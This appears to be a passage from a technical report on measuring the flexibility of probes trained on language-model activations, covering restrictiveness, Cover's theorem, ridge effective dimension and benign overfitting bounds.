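Even where the bound applies, it may not shrink as the amount of data grows. The true gap goes to zero, but the bound goes to D − e, where e is the lowest error that any model in the class achieves on the whole population, averaged over the eligible rules. For a probe that can fit every eligible rule, e is 0 and the bound stays at D regardless of how much data there is. The bound is therefore most informative for rigid models, which raise the least concern about overfitting.

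### Scoring a training procedure as it runs

Restrictiveness assumes that the researcher can find the best function in the class. Training often fails to find it, which is also why a random-label fit can underestimate Rademacher complexity. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) avoid this assumption in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, the November revision of their March paper, by scoring whatever function the training returns. For each eligible rule, they generate n examples without noise, run the whole procedure on them, and measure the returned function's error on new inputs. The procedural restrictiveness, rₙ, is the average error divided by a baseline's average error.

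The procedure includes everything that affects the result, such as the optimiser, the stopping rule and the search for good settings. If this procedure and the baseline procedure each find the best function in their class as n grows, rₙ converges to ordinary restrictiveness.

Their main result comes from comparing two ways to use the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the lottery problem. In both, the model received the data and wrote a program to predict the sure payments. In the "Completion" version, it wrote the program without running any code. In the "Agent" version, it could first run code on the data for up to 20 rounds. Completeness on the real data was almost identical, at 0.988 for Completion and 0.989 for Agent, although these public data may have been in the model's training data. Restrictiveness with 100 examples was 0.328 for Completion and 0.025 for Agent.

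The programs show where this difference came from. On made-up data, Completion used one standard family of economic models in 92% of runs, while Agent used it in 10%. On the real data, both used that family in every run. Performance on the real task therefore did not reveal that one procedure was far more flexible than the other. Similarly, linear and MLP probes on ELMo had nearly equal tagging accuracy but very different control accuracy.

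A procedure can have a high rₙ without being limited to a narrow set of functions. Completion's restrictiveness rose from 0.167 with 50 examples to 0.389 with 200, although more data should help a competent learner. Of its 100 programs for samples of 100 examples, only 72 included code to estimate numbers from the data, and only 36 used the full sample. Telling the model that it was a data scientist lowered its restrictiveness by 0.145. In a second application, on the market shares of breakfast cereals, Completion's restrictiveness was 0.871, and only one of its 200 programs successfully estimated its parameters from the data.

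Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if the baseline is a fixed function, rₙ is never lower than the restrictiveness of the set of functions the procedure could return. So a low rₙ shows that the procedure is flexible, but a high one may reflect either rigidity or bad training. Similarly, a good fit to random labels shows flexibility, but a poor fit may have either cause.

### Control tasks as a choice of rules

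These economists don't discuss probes, so the application to probes from here on is this report's own. The input is a word in its sentence, and a rule gives every such word a tag. The procedure computes h with the frozen network and trains the probe on n tagged words. The error is the proportion of wrong tags in new sentences, and the baseline always gives the most common tag.

If the eligible set contains only rules that depend on the word type, drawing a rule means choosing one random tag for each word in the vocabulary. This is a control task. Let C be the probe's accuracy on it and b the baseline's. Then

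rₙ = (1 − C) / (1 − b).

If the baseline were right 15% of the time, the procedural restrictiveness of Hewitt and Liang's tagging probes would be about 0.34 for the linear probe and 0.08 for the MLP with one hidden layer. Hewitt and Liang drew one random rule instead of averaging over many, and they made common tags more likely. One rule contains thousands of separate random tags, so a single draw may be enough unless a few very common words dominate the score.

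Selectivity also has a simple meaning in these terms. Write A for accuracy on the real tags. If the baseline is equally accurate on both tasks and perfect tagging is possible, completeness is κ = (A − b)/(1 − b), and

selectivity = A − C = (1 − b)(κ + rₙ − 1).

Selectivity therefore adds completeness and restrictiveness with equal weight. A probe with κ = 0.95 and rₙ = 0.10 has the same selectivity as one with κ = 0.55 and rₙ = 0.50, although the first tags much better and the second is much more restrictive. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang keep the two measures separate because they think the right trade-off depends on context and taste, whereas a researcher who reports only selectivity accepts equal weights without discussing them.

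### Random rules that use context

Control tasks can't detect a probe that learns for itself that "love" after "they" is a verb. A different eligible set can show whether a probe can learn rules like this.

Two yes-or-no features of the text, whether the word ends in "s" and whether the previous word is "they", have four combinations, which we assume are equally common. Assigning one of two tags to each combination gives 16 possible rules, such as "verb if the previous word is 'they', otherwise noun".

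If h contains one number for each feature, a linear probe can fit 14 of the 16 rules exactly. The remaining two assign one tag when exactly one feature is present and the other tag otherwise. No flat boundary can separate these cases, so the best linear probe gets one of the four feature combinations wrong. Its average error over all 16 rules is (2 × 1/4)/16 = 1/32. Always giving each rule's more common tag has an average error of 5/16, so the linear probe's restrictiveness is (1/32)/(5/16) = 0.1. An MLP can fit all 16 rules, so its restrictiveness is 0.

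If h contains only the word's ending, no probe's output can depend on the previous word, so the average error rises to 1/4 and restrictiveness rises to 0.8.

| Eligible rules | Linear probe, both features in h | MLP, both features in h | Either probe, only the ending in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 that use only the word's ending | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 16 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Rules that use context give the three cases different values, whereas rules about the word alone, like those of a control task, do not. These differences show that the result depends on the representation as well as the probe, as it did with random labels.

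A realistic version would use more features, such as the word itself, its last letters, its capitalisation and the words on either side. Each rule could be a small random decision tree that applies a few tests to these features and then assigns a tag. The researcher would discard trees that give nearly every word the same tag, train the usual probe on the tags from each remaining tree with the usual number of words, and score it on new sentences.

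Suppose an MLP probe gets 97% of the real tags right and averages 95% on these random rules. Its tagging score is then weak evidence that the network computes parts of speech, because the probe can learn arbitrary rules almost as well from surface features that the network preserves. If the probe averaged only 60% on the random rules, it would be less likely that it had learned the real tags from surface features in the same way.

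A probe may do better on the real tags than on random rules because the real tagging rule is easier to learn than a random tree. One remedy is to train a text-only classifier on both the real tags and the random rules, and keep the rules that it finds about as hard as the tags. If the probe still does much better on the real tags, the network has probably made them easier to extract than other functions of the same text. This comparison is only as good as the match in difficulty, which may depend on the choice of text classifier.

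### Who decides what is eligible

The researcher decides which labels count as relevant, and Fudenberg, Gao and Liang acknowledge that no single choice is correct. Economists can start from widely accepted principles, such as preferring a better lottery to a worse one, but probing has few such principles.

A poor choice of eligible rules can make almost any probe look rigid. If the rules depend on whether the sentence has an even number of letters, nearly every probe will fail to fit them and restrictiveness will be close to 1. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), which applies restrictiveness to models of how people compare options, limits the eligible set to reasonable behaviour for a similar reason, because any model that satisfies basic requirements could otherwise appear highly restrictive. But limits make the rules harder to draw. For the paper's lottery data, one requirement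 produced 93,529 inequalities, too many for the usual method of drawing rules freely and discarding those that break a constraint.

The way researchers draw the functions also affects restrictiveness. On the original 25 lotteries, prospect theory had a restrictiveness of 0.28. The March paper extended the problem to a continuous range of lotteries, obtained 0.56, and concluded that models look more restrictive on a continuous range. The November version also used a continuous range, but a narrower one with a different method of drawing functions, and obtained about 0.12. The level evidently depends on details that are easy to overlook. In all three studies, though, the parameter for the curvature of how people value money added less flexibility than either parameter for how they weight probabilities.

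The choice of error measure can reverse a ranking of models by restrictiveness. In the cereal application, the most elaborate of three economic models had the lowest restrictiveness for market shares, at 0.140 against 0.183 for the simplest. For the effect of one product's price on another's sales, it had the highest, at 0.416 against 0.267. Likewise, one probe could be more flexible when judged by accuracy and another when judged by cross-entropy.

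For probes, the best source of eligible rules is a sceptic's explanation of the score. The rules should depend on word type if the sceptic thinks the probe has stored a table of words, or on the neighbouring words if they think it reads those. The researcher should fix the set of rules before seeing the probes' performance on it, and report the average error alongside the ratio, since a weak baseline can make restrictiveness look low.

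Researchers can also test whether a ranking depends on a few unusual rules. Fudenberg and colleagues let each rule count for anything from a third to three times its original weight, then looked for weights that would reverse their results. With 100 examples, Completion remained more restrictive than prospect theory, which remained more restrictive than Agent, under all weights in this range. The same check on probes would need extra training, because it averages the error on each rule over several training samples, while estimating restrictiveness takes only one sample per rule.

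## What happens to the measure when activations have more dimensions than there are examples?

The earlier worked examples had 100,000 words and vectors of 1,000 numbers. Researchers who probe large language models often have only a few thousand labelled statements, and vectors with more numbers than that. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 2,400 true and false statements, using vectors of 5,120 numbers, the width of the open model Qwen2.5-32B. An unrestricted linear probe can then fit any labels, so its Rademacher complexity is 1 and the generalisation bound is useless.

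### Cover's theorem

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a flat boundary can produce. His theorem applies to points in general position. In d dimensions, this means that in any group of d or fewer vectors, none is a weighted sum of the others. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, restate the result. For n such vectors, the number of labellings that a boundary through the origin can separate is

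C(n, d) = 2 × Σ (n − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1.

Adding an offset to a probe is equivalent to adding one dimension, so d = 2 for the earlier example of three points on a line. The formula then gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 labellings, which matches the count by hand. For four points, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings.

When there are no more points than dimensions, C(n, d) = 2ⁿ, so every labelling is separable. The separable fraction, C(n, d)/2ⁿ, is exactly half when there are twice as many points as dimensions, and it falls abruptly around n = 2d. This fraction is the chance that a flat boundary can fit coin-flip labels, and it equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses. For 5,120 dimensions, it is 99% with 10,000 points, 50% with 10,240 and about 0.6% with 10,500.

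### 2,400 statements in 5,120 dimensions

With 2,400 statements in general position, all 2²⁴⁰⁰ labellings are separable. The activation matrix H also has rank 2,400, so the rank bound from earlier reaches its maximum of 1. This guarantees only that the true error is at most the training error plus 1, which holds for every probe. The probe may still do well on new statements, but we can't use the bound to determine whether it will.

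Real labels are often separable too. In *RAPTOR*, a study of regularised linear probes, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for a boundary with no training errors at 28 layers on each of six datasets, and found one in 152 of the 168 cases. The solver did not always converge, so some of the other 16 may also be separable.

Separable labels also leave an ordinary logistic probe with no finite optimal weights, because scaling up any weights that separate the labels lowers the training loss. Without a penalty on the norm of the weights, the final norm depends on when training stops.

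A probe with no training errors is guaranteed to do better than guessing only if its complexity is below 0.5. The next table applies the earlier bounds to 5,120 dimensions, with values above 1 shown as 1.

| Examples | Labellings a linear probe fits exactly | Rank bound (limited scores) | VC bound (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | All | 1 | 1 |
| 10,240 | Half | 0.71 | 1 |
| 20,480 | Almost none | 0.50 | 1 |
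| 51,200 | Almost none | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 204,800 | Almost none | 0.16 | 0.48 |

For accuracy, the VC bound falls below 0.5 at about 190,000 statements, nearly 80 times as many as the researcher has. The true complexity may fall below 0.5 with fewer statements, but not many fewer than 16,000 if the vectors are Gaussian. With 16,000 statements, even a least-squares probe matches about 75% of coin-flip labels, by this report's calculation. The guarantee also requires the statements to be independent, and in many datasets they aren't.

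### Why the number of dimensions can mislead

Like the rank bound, Cover's theorem counts weak directions in full. It also assumes general position, which real data often violate.

The number of labellings a probe can fit perfectly can change a lot when its flexibility has hardly changed. Suppose that two of the 2,400 statements have the same vector and the rest are linearly independent. The probe must give those two statements the same label, which halves the number of labellings it can fit perfectly. But it can still match at least 2,399 of the random labels every time, so its Rademacher complexity falls only from 1 to 0.9996.

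*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's theorem to such cases. The result uses the vectors' rank r and their Kruskal rank s, the largest number such that every group of s vectors is linearly independent. If s is at least 1, the number of separable labellings is between C(n, s) and C(n, r). If the 2,400 vectors lie in a 50-dimensional subspace and are otherwise in general position, then s = r = 50 and the count is exactly C(2,400, 50). A linear probe would then have almost no chance of fitting coin flips perfectly, even though each vector has 5,120 numbers. However, a single repeated vector reduces s to 1, which lowers the lower bound to C(n, 1) = 2.

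They also study sparse data, where each vector combines only a few directions from a fixed set. A straight boundary through the origin can label a hundred points in general position on a plane in 200 ways. If every point is on one of two lines through the origin, only four labellings are possible, however many points there are. For sparse data in general, they prove that the count depends on how the points are divided among the small subspaces that these combinations span, and that adding unused dimensions doesn't change it.

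For data made up of several such pieces, they find that the separation capacity is twice the number of dimensions spanned by the smallest piece. Separation capacity is the largest number of points for which at least half of the labellings are separable in almost every possible dataset. The smallest piece sets the limit because those datasets include some that fall entirely within it.

The number of dimensions that data span can be far larger than their intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within the data. For example, the curve (t, t², t³, …, t⁵¹²⁰) has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because t alone specifies a position on it. But any 2,400 points on the curve with different nonzero values of t are linearly independent, so a linear probe can fit every labelling of them. A low intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear probe is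 inflexible.

### The effective dimension of a regularised probe

Most researchers penalise long weights, which makes it costly for a probe to use weak directions. Ridge regression allows an exact calculation of the effect, derived here from standard linear algebra. Trained on coin flips, it chooses the w that minimises

‖σ − Hw‖² + λ‖w‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The singular values s_j of H describe how strong each direction is: s_j² is the sum of the squared activations along direction j. Each direction also has a pattern u_j, a list of n numbers with length 1 that describes how the examples vary along it.

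1. The minimum is at w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀσ.
2. The probe's scores on the training examples are Hw = Σⱼ [s_j²/(s_j² + λ)] (u_j · σ) u_j. The penalty shrinks each pattern by its own factor.
3. The agreement with the coin flips is σ · Hw / n = (1/n) Σⱼ [s_j²/(s_j² + λ)] (u_j · σ)².
4. The coins are independent and u_j has length 1, so (u_j · σ)² averages 1. The expected agreement is therefore

(1/n) Σⱼ s_j²/(s_j² + λ).

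The sum is the effective dimension. Each direction adds nearly 1 to it if s_j² is much larger than λ, 1/2 if the two are equal, and nearly 0 if s_j² is much smaller.

Suppose the activations for the 2,400 statements have 50 directions with s² = 1,000 and 2,350 with s² = 1. With λ = 10, each of the first 50 adds 0.99 to the effective dimension and each of the rest adds 0.09. The effective dimension is then 49.5 + 213.6 ≈ 263, and the agreement is 263/2,400, or about 0.11, compared with 1 without regularisation.

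It would be a mistake to conclude that this probe can barely fit random labels. The value of 0.11 describes the size of the scores, whereas accuracy depends only on their signs. If the strong directions are spread evenly over the statements, the accuracy on coin flips can be calculated too:

| λ | Effective dimension | Agreement of scores | Accuracy on coin-flip training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
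| 0 | 2,400 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 1,225 | 0.51 | 100% |
| 10 | 263 | 0.11 | 80% |
| 100 | 69 | 0.03 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 27 | 0.01 | 56% |

With λ = 10, a statement's own coin flip moves its score by 0.11 in the correct direction, while the other statements' coin flips add noise with a typical size of 0.13. The score therefore has the correct sign 80% of the time. The probe's value is 0.61 on the accuracy scale used for random-label fit.

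The agreement of 0.11 is for the one probe that ridge regression selects, and ridge regression minimises squared error rather than maximising agreement, so 0.11 isn't the Rademacher complexity of a probe class either. For the class of all probes with weights as long as this probe's typically are, the earlier bound is about 0.42.

The effective dimension gives an exact answer for squared error. If the researcher tosses new coins to relabel the same 2,400 vectors, the probe's average squared error on the new labels exceeds its training error by twice the agreement, or 0.22 here. For accuracy, training the probe on coin flips and measuring the result is safer.

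### What the activations of language models look like

How much regularisation restricts a probe depends on the spectrum of the activations, which is how their variance is divided among directions. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) finds that this spectrum roughly follows a power law, with variance falling steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest and no clear cut-off.

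The number of directions needed to cover most of the variance depends strongly on the exponent of the power law. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the variance of the k-th strongest direction inside a feed-forward layer as proportional to k^(−α). The paper describes a sharp transition near α = 1.2, where the share of directions needed to cover 80% of the variance drops from at least half to less than a tenth as α increases. The formula gives a more gradual change. For 3,072 directions, that share is 41% at α = 0.8, 18% at α = 1 and 4% at α = 1.2.

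Researchers often summarise a spectrum with the participation ratio,

(Σⱼ v_j)² / Σⱼ v_j²,

where v_j is the variance along direction j. It is 1 if all the variance is in one direction and d if it is spread evenly over d directions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which uses this measure on text embeddings, subtracts the average vector first, because otherwise the direction of the average dominates the spectrum.

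Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a participation ratio and an estimated intrinsic dimension of both around 10 in one layer of Ministral 3 8B. They used 256 logic problems in the same format, so more varied text would probably give higher values.

A probe can use more than ten directions even when the participation ratio is 10. In the ridge example, the participation ratio is about 55, but the effective dimension is 263 with λ = 10 and 2,400 with no penalty. Similarly, if s_j² follows the power law 1,000/j for 2,400 directions, the participation ratio is about 43, but the effective dimension with λ = 10 is about 321. Only 100 directions have s_j² of at least 10, and they contribute 69 of the 321. The rest comes from the many weaker directions, which the participation ratio gives little weight to.

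### Very large coordinates and changes of scale

Language models also have massive activations, which are a few coordinates far larger than the others. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a definition that requires a size above 100 and at least 1,000 times the layer's median. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that there are usually fewer than ten. They often occur at the first token of a text, a full stop or a line break, and they make that token's vector so long that it creates a dominant singular value. A researcher who reads the vector at each statement's final full stop may therefore include them.

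Massive activations can inflate measures based on the length of activation vectors. Suppose each of the 5,120 coordinates has a typical size of 1, but for one word in 20 a single coordinate is 1,000. The mean squared length rises from 5,120 to about 55,000, so the bound for limited weights more than triples. The effective dimension rises by no more than 1, because the probe has gained at most one useful direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the vectors with massive activations are nearly the same for different inputs, so a probe can do little with them to tell those inputs apart.

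Changing the scale of all the activations has a larger effect on a ridge probe. If every activation in the earlier example were ten times larger and λ stayed at 10, the effective dimension would rise from 263 to about 2,186, and the agreement from 0.11 to 0.91. The representation would contain the same information, and the model would hardly be affected. McClendon and colleagues explain that each block normalises its input and depends much more on a vector's direction than on its length. A probe trained on raw activations is affected because its input isn't normalised.

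Gao and colleagues deal with this by standardising each coordinate to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training set, so that a few high-variance coordinates don't dominate the penalty. But standardising also scales up low-variance coordinates. With 2,400 statements, the squared singular values then average about 5,120, so a penalty of 10 would hardly restrict a typical direction. Gao and colleagues try 100 penalties for each probe, from 0.01 to 10,000 when the loss is summed over examples. A value of λ therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how they scaled the activations and whether they summed or averaged the loss.

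### Separability without a trained probe

When every labelling is separable, it is more informative to measure how easily the real labels separate. Manifold capacity does this without training a probe. Chun and colleagues use a version based on how many dimensions would be enough to separate two classes after a random projection.

They multiply each vector by its label, +1 or −1. A boundary through the origin separates the classes if some w has a positive product with every one of these signed vectors. The signed vectors generate a cone, which contains all their sums with non-negative weights. If t is a random Gaussian vector and Π(t) is the closest point to it in the cone, then

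N* = average of ‖Π(t)‖², and capacity = 2/N*.

N* is approximately the number of random dimensions a linear probe needs to fit the labels perfectly. If all the signed vectors point the same way, N* is 1/2. If n of them are perpendicular to each other, N* is n/2, which matches Cover's threshold of two points per dimension. For 2,400 statements with random labels, N* would be about 1,200. If it were 100 for the real labels, a linear probe could still fit both sets perfectly in the full space, but the lower N* would mean that the arrangement of the vectors suits the real labels much better.

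Chun and colleagues had Ministral evaluate nested true-or-false expressions one step at a time. The capacity for a step's answer rose just before the model wrote that answer, then fell quickly. It rose again, but by less, when a later step depended on the answer. Linear probes still recovered the answer with over 90% accuracy during the next two steps, when capacity was near the random baseline. The team concludes that the answer was still stored but no longer ready for use.

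The measurements support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Capacity is high when the classes differ along a large share of the activations' variation, so that random projections preserve the difference. But a later layer doesn't have to use random projections and could read an answer from one weak direction, as the trained probe did. Low capacity therefore shows that the answer is less prominent in the activations, but not that the model can't use it.

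### The ratio of examples to dimensions

Gao and colleagues analyse how well a ridge-penalised logistic probe predicts new examples when the number of examples n and the number of dimensions d grow together at a fixed ratio n/d. They assume Gaussian vectors and a true direction that determines the probability of each label. They split the probe's weight vector into a part of length a along the true direction and a part of length b perpendicular to it. As n and d grow, a and b approach fixed values that depend on n/d, the penalty and how strongly the true direction determines the labels.

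Accuracy depends on the probe only through a/b. If the true direction determines the labels without any noise, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(a/b)/π,

so a/b = 1 gives 75% and a/b = 3 gives about 90%. The same ratio determines how similar two probes would be if the researcher trained them on separate samples. Their cosine similarity is about a²/(a² + b²), or 0.5 and 0.9 in these two cases.

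Across six language models and six datasets, choosing the penalty on validation data instead of fixing it improved accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average over layers. It also made the probe's direction more stable. When the researchers repeatedly removed a random 20% of the training data, the median similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90 with the chosen penalty and 0.81 with the fixed one.

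Gao and colleagues also conclude that accuracy on real activations depends mainly on n/d, not on n. They trained probes on samples of six sizes in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and compared the accuracies with their theory's predictions. The median rank correlation was 0.86. But the number of dimensions was fixed within each combination, so n and n/d always rose together, and the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. The correlations are also the highest found over a range of penalties, so the agreement looks stronger than it would with a penalty fixed in advance.

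A better test would compare models of different widths at the same ratio of examples to dimensions. With 2,400 statements, the ratio is 0.59 for a model with 4,096 dimensions and 0.29 for one with 8,192. If accuracy depends on this ratio, the wider model could score lower even if it represented truth equally well.

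## How can a probe that fits any labels still predict new examples, and what is left of the guarantee?

A linear probe with 5,120 dimensions and only 2,400 training statements has no useful generalisation bound, but it can still do well on new statements. *Before the Choice* (2026) probes a language model with 5,376-dimensional activations. The probe's score on a sensitivity test rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 852. Even a linear probe could probably have fitted any labels at each of these sizes, so the probe's capacity was at its maximum throughout and can't explain the improvement.

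### Image networks that fitted random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) provided the best-known evidence that a model flexible enough to fit random labels can still predict new examples well, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained image classifiers on correct labels and again on random ones, with the same settings. On the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, a network with 1.6 million weights fitted every label both times. On new photographs, it was right 85.75% of the time after training on correct labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, which is about chance for ten classes.

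On the much larger ImageNet dataset, with 1,000 classes, another network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Adding dropout and a penalty on the weights lowered this only to 91.2%.

The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same architecture, photographs and training method, but the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with correct labels and 90 with random ones. A guarantee that ignores the labels has to cover both runs, so it must allow a gap of 90 points. Rademacher complexity ignores the labels, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that it was about 1 for these networks and gave no useful bound on the gap.

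This argument does not always apply to bounds that depend on the labels. *Fit without fear* (2021) notes that some of these bounds can still be useful for models that fit their training data perfectly, provided the labels contain little noise. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) found that the size of a network's weights, divided by its margin, was always higher after training on random labels than on true ones, and that the difference grew with the size of the training set.

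Reducing capacity for its own sake may not help either. *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* penalised networks for making random labels easy to predict, but this did not improve generalisation.

### Which perfect fit training finds

A linear probe that can fit any labels can still generalise, but whether it does depends on which of the perfectly fitting probes training finds. The 2,400 training vectors span at most 2,400 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,720 dimensions perpendicular to all of them. Adding weight in those dimensions changes no training score but can change the scores of new statements by any amount. So infinitely many probes fit the training labels perfectly, and many of them are useless on new statements.

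For a probe trained on squared error, Zhang and colleagues derive the answer in three steps:

1. Start with all weights at zero. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of training vectors to the weights, so w always has the form Hᵀα, where the rows of H are the training vectors.
2. If training ends in a perfect fit, Hw = y, where y is the list of labels. Therefore HHᵀα = y.
3. If the training vectors are linearly independent, this equation has only one solution, which gives

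ŵ = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y.

Any other perfect fit is ŵ plus a nonzero vector perpendicular to the training vectors, so it is longer than ŵ. Statisticians call ŵ the minimum-norm interpolator, where "norm" means length.

The score for a new vector h is h · ŵ, a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights depend on the dot products of h with the training vectors, so a new statement tends to get the label of the training statements it resembles. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this method on the handwritten digits in MNIST and got only 1.2% of new digits wrong. Penalising the weights did not improve the result.

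Logistic probes behave similarly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that without a penalty, the weights grow forever but their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the closest training examples. This is again a minimum-norm solution, since the shortest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side point in this direction and have length 1/margin.

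*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that margin bounds can then account for good generalisation. But Soudry and colleagues showed that the direction converges very slowly, so a researcher who stops training early should measure the margin rather than assume it is the largest possible.

The choice of optimiser also matters. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) note in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that in some settings Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, finds the perfect fit whose largest weight is as small as possible. In those settings, the ordinary length of the weights may be the wrong quantity to report.

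### When fitting the mistakes does no harm

Some training labels are usually wrong, and a probe that fits every label fits the wrong ones too. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this does little damage to the minimum-norm solution. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the labels. Up to constant factors, the noise adds

σ² (k/n + n/R)

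to the squared error on new examples. Here k is the number of strong directions in the activations, and R is the participation ratio of the remaining directions.

The noise is harmless if there are few strong directions and a great many weak ones of similar variance. The probe then has enough data to estimate the weights on the strong directions, and it spreads the noise thinly over the weak ones, where the noise's effects on a new example mostly cancel. The total variance must also be small compared with n times the variance of the strongest direction, or the probe loses part of the signal. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) describes the same tradeoff between preserving the signal and limiting harm from noise.

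Probes on language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. In 5,120 dimensions, R is at most 5,120, so with 2,400 statements n/R is at least 0.47. If the variance of the j-th strongest direction is proportional to 1/j, and we count the first 500 directions as strong, R is about 3,000 and n/R is 0.8.

*Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2026) gives an exact formula for a simple case in which one direction has 1 + γ times the variance of each of the others. Let c = d/n be the number of dimensions per example. When c is above 1, label noise with variance σ² adds σ²/(c − 1) to the squared error. If annotators mislabel 1% of the statements, for example, σ² is about 0.04 for labels of +1 and −1.

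| Statements (5,120 dimensions) | c | Squared error added by 1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.2 | 0.004 |
| 2,400 | 2.13 | 0.035 |
| 5,000 | 1.024 | 1.65 |

Always predicting 0 has a squared error of 1, so with 5,000 statements, the 1% that are mislabelled would ruin the probe. Collecting more data makes this problem worse until the number of examples passes the number of dimensions. A penalty on the weights helps because the probe no longer has to fit every wrong label.

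Researchers call overfitting benign if the extra error goes to zero, tempered if it settles at a positive value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. Li and Sonthalia find that overfitting can be catastrophic when the labels follow the strong direction and both c and γ grow, with γ growing more slowly than c².

This result is less alarming for probes than it sounds. In their set-up, the variance of the correct answers grows with γ, whereas a probe's labels have a fixed variance. Rearranging their formula shows that, apart from noise, the probe misses a share

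(1 − 1/c) × (c/(c + γ))²

of the correct answers' variance. This share is always below 1. For 2,400 statements, it is 53% if all directions are equally strong and 1.6% if γ = 10. One moderately strong direction is therefore enough for a perfect fit to generalise well, provided the labels follow it.

The conditions for benign overfitting are different for other kinds of probe. Barzilai and Shamir prove that for the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, the extra error can grow with the logarithm of n, the number of training examples, even on simple data. For two-layer networks, *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) cites a case in which benign overfitting requires about n² log n dimensions. With 2,400 statements, that is about 45 million dimensions, so the result doesn't show that MLP probes overfit benignly.

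### The dispute over uniform bounds

The basic bound limits the largest gap between training error and true error across a whole class of functions, an approach called uniform convergence. After Zhang and colleagues' experiment, an obvious fix was to shrink the class to the functions that training finds. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that even this can fail for a linear classifier.

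In their example, each input has two parts. The first carries the label, and the second is random noise with a squared length of about 32, spread over far more dimensions than there are training examples. Training takes one step, adding up the inputs labelled +1 and subtracting those labelled −1. The first part of an input then contributes 4 to the score in the correct direction. The contribution of the second part depends on the input:

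| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | Correct |
| New example | 4 | about 0, give or take 1 | Almost always correct |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | Wrong |

The "give or take 1" assumes 1,000 noise dimensions per training example. The classifier generalises almost perfectly, but it misclassifies every example in a copy of its training set with the noise reversed. The noise is symmetric, so this reversed set was as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform bound has to hold for nearly all samples and every classifier in the class at once, including this classifier on this reversed set. The classifier's true error is almost 0 and its error on the reversed set is 1, so the bound must be close to 1, even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all of which generalise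 well.

The margin bound from earlier is no better. The weights have length 6√n and the inputs have length √32, so with a margin of 36, the complexity term is 4 × 6 × √32 / 36, or about 3.8, however many examples there are.

Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a real network. As they increased the number n of handwritten digits in its training set, test error fell roughly in proportion to n^(−0.43), while two published bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68.

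One objection to Nagarajan and Kolter's proof is that it needs a two-sided bound, which also limits how far the sample error can exceed the true error, while a researcher only worries about the true error exceeding the sample error. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that no such result is possible for one-sided bounds, because if every classifier in the class has a true error below 1%, none can have a true error more than 1% above its sample error. But this is little help in practice, because a researcher would already have to know that the true errors were small. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledged the limitation and said that making the existing tools one-sided was not straightforward.

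Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply a uniform bound to a simpler stand-in for the classifier, such as one trained on the same data without the label noise. They then bound the classifier's error in terms of the stand-in's.

The reply most relevant to probes is by Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*. They consider only probes that fit the training sample perfectly and have weights of length at most B. For Gaussian data, with high probability, every such probe has a true squared error of at most about

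B² M² / n,

where M² is the mean squared length of the activation vectors. This is the square of the earlier complexity bound for limited weights, B√(M²/n). Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexample doesn't apply, because their classifier gets the reversed sample wrong and so doesn't count as a perfect fit to it.

In this result, the capacity term reflects label noise through the norm, because fitting noisier labels takes a larger weight norm. This answers a doubt in *Fit without fear*, that a capacity term would have to reflect the noise level "magically". If the labels are pure noise and there are enough weak directions, B²M²/n is about σ², the lowest possible error.

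Koehler and colleagues proved this only for Gaussian data and linear models. Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, have a related result that doesn't assume Gaussian data. Suppose a minimum-norm probe predicts each example after fitting all the earlier ones, as in the online code for description length. Its squared error on an example equals the increase in ‖ŵ‖² needed to fit that example, multiplied by a factor of at most L², where L is the length of the longest activation vector. The increases add up to the final ‖ŵ‖², and every mistake costs at least 1, so

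number of mistakes ≤ L² ‖ŵ‖².

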